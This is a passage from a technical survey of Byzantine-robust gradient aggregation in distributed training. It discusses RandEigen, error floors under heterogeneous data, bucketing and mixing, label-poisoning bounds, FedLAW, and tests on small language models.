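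This is far from a proof that strong aggregation requires a lot of computation. It relies on the best algorithms known, and approximate ones already take only about n²d operations. The chosen inputs are also easier than they seem, because two corrupted vectors along the same direction have an inner product of about d, compared with about √d for two honest gradients. At ε = 0.2, comparing 500 random pairs would almost certainly reveal both directions, in time that doesn't grow with n. Choudhary and colleagues limit their conclusion to deterministic rules meant to work for all distributions.

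In theory, faster rules already existed. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) gives one whose running time is nd divided by a power of ε. Choudhary and colleagues give that power as six, which multiplies nd by a million at ε = 0.1. They also object that the rule needs an optimisation solver that nobody has made efficient for large d.

### RandEigen

In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) responded with RandEigen, which filters whole gradients at once. The server first multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces each gradient from d numbers to about 100·log d, or roughly 1,250 for a model with 262,000 parameters. With high probability, this changes the distances between gradients by at most about 10%. The server then finds the reduced gradients' direction of largest variance by power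 iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by their covariance matrix until the vector lines up with that direction.

In each pass, the server removes workers at random, with probability proportional to their distance from the average along the leading direction, and always removes the furthest one. The loop stops when the largest variance barely changes between passes, when at most (1 − 5ε)n workers remain, or after 2εn passes. The server then averages the remaining workers' full gradients. This method requires ε but not the variance of the honest workers' gradients, so an attacker has no fixed threshold to stay below.

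Lee and colleagues claim the first strong rule whose running time is proportional to nd up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed ε, the 2018 algorithm already had this running time in theory, but RandEigen is much simpler to run. In their tests, RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as the standard filter, which decomposes the covariance matrix, at 1,000 dimensions and over 300 times as fast above 8,000. For 100 workers, the table of inner products would take fewer operations than the random projection alone, because 100 is much smaller than 1,250.

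### What RandEigen's proof covers

The proof requires ε to be at most 1/12 and the honest gradients to be stable, which means roughly that leaving out any fraction 5ε of them does not move their mean far. The stability condition is mild because, even at ε = 1/12, the bound for overlapping sets limits this movement to 0.85σ, and the proof allows up to 4.5σ. Here σ² is now the largest variance in any direction of the honest gradients actually sent.

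The guarantee itself is weak, however. The expected bias is at most

√20·(2/ε + 2)·σ

which is 116σ at ε = 1/12 and 903σ at ε = 0.01. The bound grows as corruption becomes rarer, while the best possible error shrinks in proportion to √ε. "Near-optimal" therefore means only that, for a fixed ε, the factor does not depend on d.

With few workers, σ is also large. For 100 workers, 262,000 parameters and equal noise in every coordinate, σ is about 54 times the noise in one coordinate. At ε = 1/12, the theorem's bound on the shift is then more than ten times the length of the noise in a single honest gradient.

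The random projection also weakens the guarantee. Lee and colleagues show that each worker's removal probability is within 0.11 of its value without projection, except with probability at most 8/d^0.225, where d is the number of parameters. This bound is 48% for 262,000 parameters and 12% for 134 million, so it offers little assurance for the smaller model. They state the final guarantee only as an average over the server's random choices.

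### Tests of RandEigen

The experimental results were much more favourable than the theorem. Lee and colleagues ran HiDRA with a fifth of the workers corrupted, well above the 1/12 that the proof covers. They trained image classifiers with 100 workers and fine-tuned the language model BERT with 20 workers to classify the sentiment of sentences.

| Task | Plain average, no attack | Blockwise filter under HiDRA | RandEigen under HiDRA |
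|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.5% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Clothing images | 81.1% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment | 94.5% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen performed about as well as the blockwise filter against the other attacks and lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points when no worker was corrupted. In centralised training, where the server filters the gradients of single examples, it reduced the success rates of two data-poisoning attacks from 87% and 93% to below 5%.

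These results show that RandEigen stops the version of HiDRA designed for the blockwise filter. Lee and colleagues say this is partly because the attack was fitted to the old threshold, and they did not redesign it for RandEigen. An attacker who knows how RandEigen works might do better, for instance by making sure the corrupted gradients don't stand out in the leading direction of the whole gradient. The safeguard on the number of workers is also missing at ε = 0.2, because (1 − 5ε)n is then zero.

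The filter can exclude many updates from honest workers, as an independent experiment found. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, fine-tuned language models of up to 410 million parameters with 30 workers. Some workers used text with a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that could later prove that the model had learned from their data. The server used RandEigen to remove these workers' influence. RandEigen excluded over 90% of the watermarked updates and left the watermark undetectable in the model, but about half of the updates it excluded came from the other workers. The model's loss rose by at most 0.34%.

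When the other workers also trained on generated text and the watermark was switched off, nothing distinguished the two groups. RandEigen still excluded about 40% of the updates from the workers it was meant to find, and 93% of all the updates it excluded came from the other workers. RandEigen doesn't need a known variance, but a filter with a well-chosen variance threshold would probably have stopped sooner.

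All the workers in this experiment followed the protocol, but the filter excluded those with watermarked text because their data differed from the majority's in a consistent direction. A hospital that treats an unusual group of patients could lose its influence on a shared model in the same way.

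## From error in one step to error in the trained model

Training combines thousands of aggregates, so a bound on the error of one does not by itself limit the error of the final model. The errors could cancel, accumulate or level off. When honest workers hold different data, the errors can level off above zero, and no aggregation rule can guarantee that they won't.

### The aggregate as an inexact gradient

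Let ℓ(θ) be the loss averaged over the honest workers' data. Suppose for now that each honest worker computes its gradient from all of its data, so there is no sampling noise. The aggregate is then F = ∇ℓ(θ) + e, where e is the aggregation error. If the honest workers' gradients have an average squared distance of at most G² from their mean, a rule with robustness coefficient κ guarantees

‖e‖² ≤ κG²

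Gaucher and colleagues show that this bound is enough to analyse training, because existing results in optimisation theory on descent with inexact gradients hold whatever the source of the error.

Suppose the curvature of ℓ lies between h and L in every direction, with h above zero. The upper limit on the curvature implies

ℓ(θ − γF) ≤ ℓ(θ) − γ⟨∇ℓ(θ), F⟩ + ½Lγ²‖F‖²

If the step size γ is at most 1/L, substituting ∇ℓ(θ) + e for F gives

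ℓ(θ − γF) ≤ ℓ(θ) − ½γ(‖∇ℓ(θ)‖² − ‖e‖²)

A step therefore lowers the loss whenever the true gradient is longer than the error. The excess loss is the amount by which ℓ(θ) exceeds its minimum. The lower limit on the curvature implies that ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖² is at least 2h times the excess loss, so

new excess loss ≤ (1 − γh)·(old excess loss) + ½γκG²

Over many steps the effect of the starting point fades, and the bound on the excess loss approaches

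κG²/(2h)

This is the error floor. Gaucher and colleagues derive the same expression, with a constant twice as large, from an existing theorem. The floor does not depend on the step size, so smaller steps slow the approach to it without lowering it.

### An example where more rounds make the model worse

Suppose 20 workers train a model with one parameter, θ, and four of the workers are corrupted. Each honest worker has the loss ½(θ − c)², where c is the value of θ that best fits its data. Twelve honest workers have c = 0 and four have c = 1, so the average honest loss is lowest at θ = 0.25. The corrupted workers behave exactly like honest workers with c = 0.

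In every round, 16 workers send θ and four send θ − 1. A trimmed mean that drops four values from each end discards all four values of θ − 1 and returns θ. With a step size of 0.5, the parameter halves in each round.

| Round | θ | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.031 |

Training passes through the best value in round 2 and then moves away from it, because the server cannot detect that it should stop there. With κ = ⅓, G² = 0.1875 and h = 1, the formula gives a floor of 0.03125, and training ends at exactly that value.

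Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use the same kind of construction to prove a general result. Suppose a rule has a finite robustness coefficient for k corrupted workers, and f ≤ k workers are actually corrupted. For some honest losses, training with a constant step size then either never moves or keeps returning to an excess loss of at least

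kG²/(2h(n − f − k))

This holds even if workers take many steps on their own data between reports.

Keeping records of earlier rounds does not help in this example. The four workers with c = 1 could be the corrupted ones, in which case the best θ is 0. All 20 workers send the same values in both cases, in every round, so the server can never tell which case it is in. Whatever θ it settles on is at least 0.125 from one of the two optima, at a cost of at least 0.0078 in excess loss. This equals the lower bound that Gaucher and colleagues quote for any distributed algorithm, which in its simplest form is

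(G²/(8h)) · f/(n − 2f)

Momentum and larger batches can remove sampling noise, but they leave this floor in place because it comes from differences between the workers' data.

### Losses that are not convex

Without a positive lower limit on the curvature, a small gradient no longer implies a small excess loss, but the inequality for a single step still holds. Adding it up over T steps with γ = 1/L bounds the average squared length of the true gradient by

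2L(ℓ(θ₀) − ℓ*)/T + κG²

where ℓ* is the lowest possible loss. The first term vanishes as T grows and the second remains. In the example, κG² is 0.0625, so the final gradient can have a length of 0.25, which is its actual length at θ = 0.

*Fixing by Mixing* proves a bound for a single returned model instead of an average over rounds. The server can't observe the true gradient, so it returns the parameters at which the aggregate had the smallest norm. The squared norm of the true gradient there is at most 4κG² + 4L(ℓ(θ₀) − ℓ*)/T. For random batches with momentum, the paper proves a similar bound on the expected squared norm, in which the sampling-noise term falls as 1/√T but a term of 36κG² remains however large T is.

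As with Krum's guarantee, a small gradient does not rule out a poor model.

### Honest workers who look like outliers

The floor is proportional to G², so it disappears when all honest workers have the same expected gradient. When their data differ, a worker with rare data sends unusual gradients, and a rule that rejects outliers discards information that only that worker could provide. In the example, the trimmed mean ignores the only four workers with c = 1.

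Chen and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10. They divided the images among 16 workers in three ways, trained a ResNet-20 classifier with the trimmed mean, and varied the number of values trimmed from each end. Corrupted workers sent random vectors. The table shows test accuracy for the most uneven and most even divisions.

| Values trimmed from each end | Uneven data, none corrupted | Even data, none corrupted | Uneven data, four corrupted | Even data, four corrupted |
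|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With no corrupted workers, the heaviest trimming lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points on uneven data and by about two points on evenly spread data. At that level of trimming, accuracy on uneven data was almost the same with four corrupted workers as with none, so the trimming itself probably caused most of the loss. But under attack, trimming only three values instead of four was worse, leaving accuracy on uneven data close to chance.

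Heterogeneity can also lower the share of corrupted workers that training can tolerate. Workers' gradients often differ more when the parameters are far from the optimum, so Gaucher and colleagues allow the average squared distance to be as large as G² + R²‖∇ℓ(θ)‖², where R² sets how fast this bound grows with the squared norm of the gradient. Part of the aggregation error can then grow in proportion to the gradient's norm, and if κR² reaches 1, that part can cancel the gradient completely.

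Suppose a parameter affects the loss of only four of the 16 honest workers. Those four send 4θ and the other twelve send 0, so the true gradient is θ and R² is 3. If the four corrupted workers also send 0, the trimmed mean discards every value of 4θ and returns 0, so the parameter never moves, however far it is from its best value.

Gaucher and colleagues quote a limit for all methods, which is that no guarantee is possible once the corrupted share exceeds

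1/(2 + R²)

For R² = 3 the limit is 20%, the share in the example. R² can be as large as 2(L/h − 1), which for L/h = 10 lowers the limit to 5%. The breakdown point of one half for a single aggregate therefore doesn't apply to training when the workers' losses have very different shapes.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing averages random groups of workers, and nearest-neighbour mixing averages each gradient with those closest to it. Both bring the honest inputs closer together before the server applies a robust rule. Mixing helps most when the honest workers are nearly evenly split. Suppose nine honest workers send 0, seven send 1, and four corrupted workers also send 1. The median is 1, while the honest mean is 0.4375. Mixing replaces each input with the average of the 16 inputs nearest to it, including itself. Each 0 becomes 0.4375 (nine 0s and seven 1s), and each 1 becomes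 0.6875 (eleven 1s and five 0s). The median is then 0.6875, so its distance from the honest mean falls from 0.56 to 0.25.

Mixing does not help the four workers with c = 1 in the earlier example. It moves their gradients three quarters of the way towards the majority, but they remain the four most extreme values, so the trimmed mean still drops them. For rules such as Krum and the geometric median, mixing reduces the guaranteed floor to order (f/n)·G². This is the best possible order, and no method can remove the floor entirely.

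*Fixing by Mixing* also tested bucketing in its experiment on digits divided unevenly among 17 workers, four of which were corrupted. The next table shows the results for the geometric median under each attack. In the mimicry attack, the corrupted workers copy an honest worker, which gives that worker's data too much weight.

| Attack | Geometric median alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
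| Hidden shift | 92.0% | 39.8% | 81.3% |
| Reversed step | 65.6% | 44.7% | 75.3% |
| Gradients with flipped signs | 57.9% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| Flipped labels | 93.9% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
| Mimicry | 96.9% | 97.7% | 97.2% |

Mixing was best against only one of the five attacks, but none of its results were very bad. For Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, mixing gave the best accuracy under all five attacks. With bucketing, these three rules reached only 36% to 43% accuracy under the worst attack.

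Bucketing probably did badly here because it raises the share of corrupted inputs. Averaging the gradients of 17 workers in pairs gives nine values, and four corrupted workers can spoil four of them, which is close to half. Trimming four values from each end then leaves only the middle one, so the trimmed mean equals the median.

The difference was also large on CIFAR-10 with only two of the 17 workers corrupted. Under the hidden shift with moderately uneven data, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median with bucketing ended near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while all the rules with mixing did far better. Mixing compares every pair of gradients, so it takes about as much computation as Krum.

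### When the plain mean does better

The case for robust rules assumes that a corrupted worker can send anything. If it can only change the labels of its examples, the plain mean may have a lower floor. In the 20-worker example, the mean of all workers' gradients is zero at θ = 0.2, which gives an excess loss of 0.00125, while the trimmed mean's excess loss is 25 times as large. The corrupted workers could do more harm to the plain mean by sending other values, but if those values must be within a distance A of the honest mean, they can shift the plain mean by at most 0.2A. The trimmed mean's error is 0.25, so the plain mean has the better worst case when A is below 1.25.

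Peng and colleagues generalise this comparison. Let Z be the largest distance of an honest worker's expected gradient from the honest mean, and A the largest distance of a label-poisoned one. For an algorithm that does not know in advance which workers are honest, the average squared gradient cannot always go below order

ε²·min(A², Z²)

where ε is the corrupted share. The mean's floor is of order ε²A², so it is optimal up to a constant when A is no larger than Z. This holds for any corrupted share, whereas the guarantee for the trimmed mean breaks down at one half. For centred clipping the floor is of order εZ². With a tenth of the workers corrupted and A about equal to Z, that is ten times the mean's floor if we ignore constants.

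A and Z are of similar size when the workers' data differ strongly. In softmax regression, the size of the inputs limits how far changed labels can move a gradient. If each honest worker has examples of only one class, its gradient is already about that far from the average. A robust rule then adds error by rejecting useful gradients to block a corrupted one that could do little harm.

Peng and colleagues measured A and Z during training to check this, and found them close when each worker held one class. They also tried a stronger attack, in which the poisoned worker gives each example the label that the current model considers least likely. The mean was still the most accurate method with single-class workers, for both softmax regression and small neural networks, although every method did worse than training without an attack.

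The advantage disappears when the honest workers' data are similar. Z is then small, but A stays large, so rejecting outliers adds little error and prevents substantial harm. With moderately uneven data, two other defences, FABA and LFighter, gave the best results on softmax regression. FABA repeatedly discards the gradient furthest from the average, and LFighter looks for the small, dense cluster of gradients that flipped labels tend to produce.

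The result also fails if corrupted workers can send arbitrary vectors or use inputs of unlimited size, because A is then unbounded. For neural networks, the bound on A was measured under two particular attacks, not proved. A server that uses the mean therefore has to be confident that workers compute their gradients correctly, which is hard to verify when the workers run on their own machines.

### Faster training and learned weights

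The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to L/h for gradient descent and to √(L/h) for accelerated methods, which use information from earlier steps to choose the next one. For L/h = 100, acceleration could mean ten times fewer rounds. Gaucher and colleagues prove that their accelerated method reaches an error floor of the same order as ordinary descent. Earlier theory suggested that acceleration would raise the floor by a factor of √(L/h), because the faster method also accumulates errors.

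However, the accelerated method's guarantee holds for a smaller share of corrupted workers than ordinary descent's. If the workers' losses differ as much as the theory allows, the tolerated share is of order h/L for ordinary descent and (h/L)^1.5 for the accelerated method. For L/h = 100, these are about 1% and 0.1%, ignoring constants. The best earlier results for acceleration gave about 0.01%.

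Gaucher and colleagues also propose a method for servers whose own loss function resembles the honest workers' average loss. The server does more computation on its own loss in each round, and the number of rounds needed depends on how much the two losses differ in curvature. If they are very similar, few rounds are enough.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) presents FedLAW, which chooses the workers' weights and the model parameters together to minimise the weighted loss, rather than giving every accepted worker the same weight. It limits the weight of any one worker and the number of workers with non-zero weights. In each round, the server sends out a trial update, and the workers report their losses and gradients at the new parameters. The server then raises the weights of workers whose gradients agree with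 the trial step and lowers those of workers with high losses.

Parsa and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean or the median on handwritten digits with 200 workers, 40% of them corrupted. The method may still disadvantage honest workers with rare data, since they often have high losses, while a corrupted worker can report a loss of zero.

The theorem for FedLAW also gives a weak bound when there are many workers. It assumes that no corrupted gradient is longer than the longest honest one, which the server tries to ensure by clipping. One term in the bound on the bias is 2fH/√(n − f), where H is the root-mean-square distance of the honest workers' expected gradients from their mean. With a fifth of the workers corrupted, this term is 4.5H for 100 workers and 14H for 1,000. With the same fraction corrupted, the trimmed mean's error is at most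 0.58 times the root-mean-square spread of the gradients it receives, however many workers there are.

### How large the tested models are

Most of the experimental evidence comes from small image classifiers. Peng and colleagues used networks with 50 neurons per layer and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers. *Fixing by Mixing* also used small convolutional networks. Most attacks and defences since 2017 have been tested on the same few data sets of digits, clothing and tiny colour images, typically with 10 to 100 workers.

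Fewer tests have used language models. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) pretrained ALBERT-large with gradient clipping, from random initial parameters, on 16 cloud machines with one GPU each. The model reuses the same weights in all its layers, which reduces how much data the machines exchange. Each run took two to three days.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent test of a classical rule. Five honest and two corrupted workers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (1.2 billion) to sort news articles and questions by topic. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so the rule aggregated far fewer numbers than each model has parameters.

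Li and colleagues compared MultiKrum with FoolsGold and FLTrust. FoolsGold reduces the weight of workers whose updates keep pointing in the same direction, and FLTrust compares each update with one computed from clean data on the server. Their own method, HMP-GAE, uses a neural network to score updates by their relations to groups of other updates. The table gives accuracy averaged over 50 rounds.

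| Method | News, Qwen | News, Llama | Questions, Qwen | Questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 85.7% | 89.2% | 54.1% | 62.5% |
| FoolsGold | 88.0% | 89.6% | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| FLTrust | 87.5% | 90.2% | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| HMP-GAE | 89.0% | 91.4% | 61.1% | 66.5% |

MultiKrum came last in all four cases, and on the news task it sometimes gave a corrupted update the same weight as an uncorrupted one. But the comparison includes neither a plain average nor a run without attackers, so we can't tell how much harm the attack did or how much MultiKrum prevented.

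FoolsGold excluded both corrupted workers on the news task, but it also gave one honest worker a weight near zero in most rounds. Its average accuracy stayed competitive, so testing on common topics can fail to show that the model didn't learn from one worker's data.

Larger models may also need protection at other points in training. In pipeline-parallel training, each worker holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next worker, so a corrupted worker can spoil those results before an aggregation rule receives any gradient. *SENTINEL* (2026) verifies the work at each stage. In tests of decentralised language-model training with hundreds of workers, it detected corruption with an F1 score above 90%. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of corrupted workers found.
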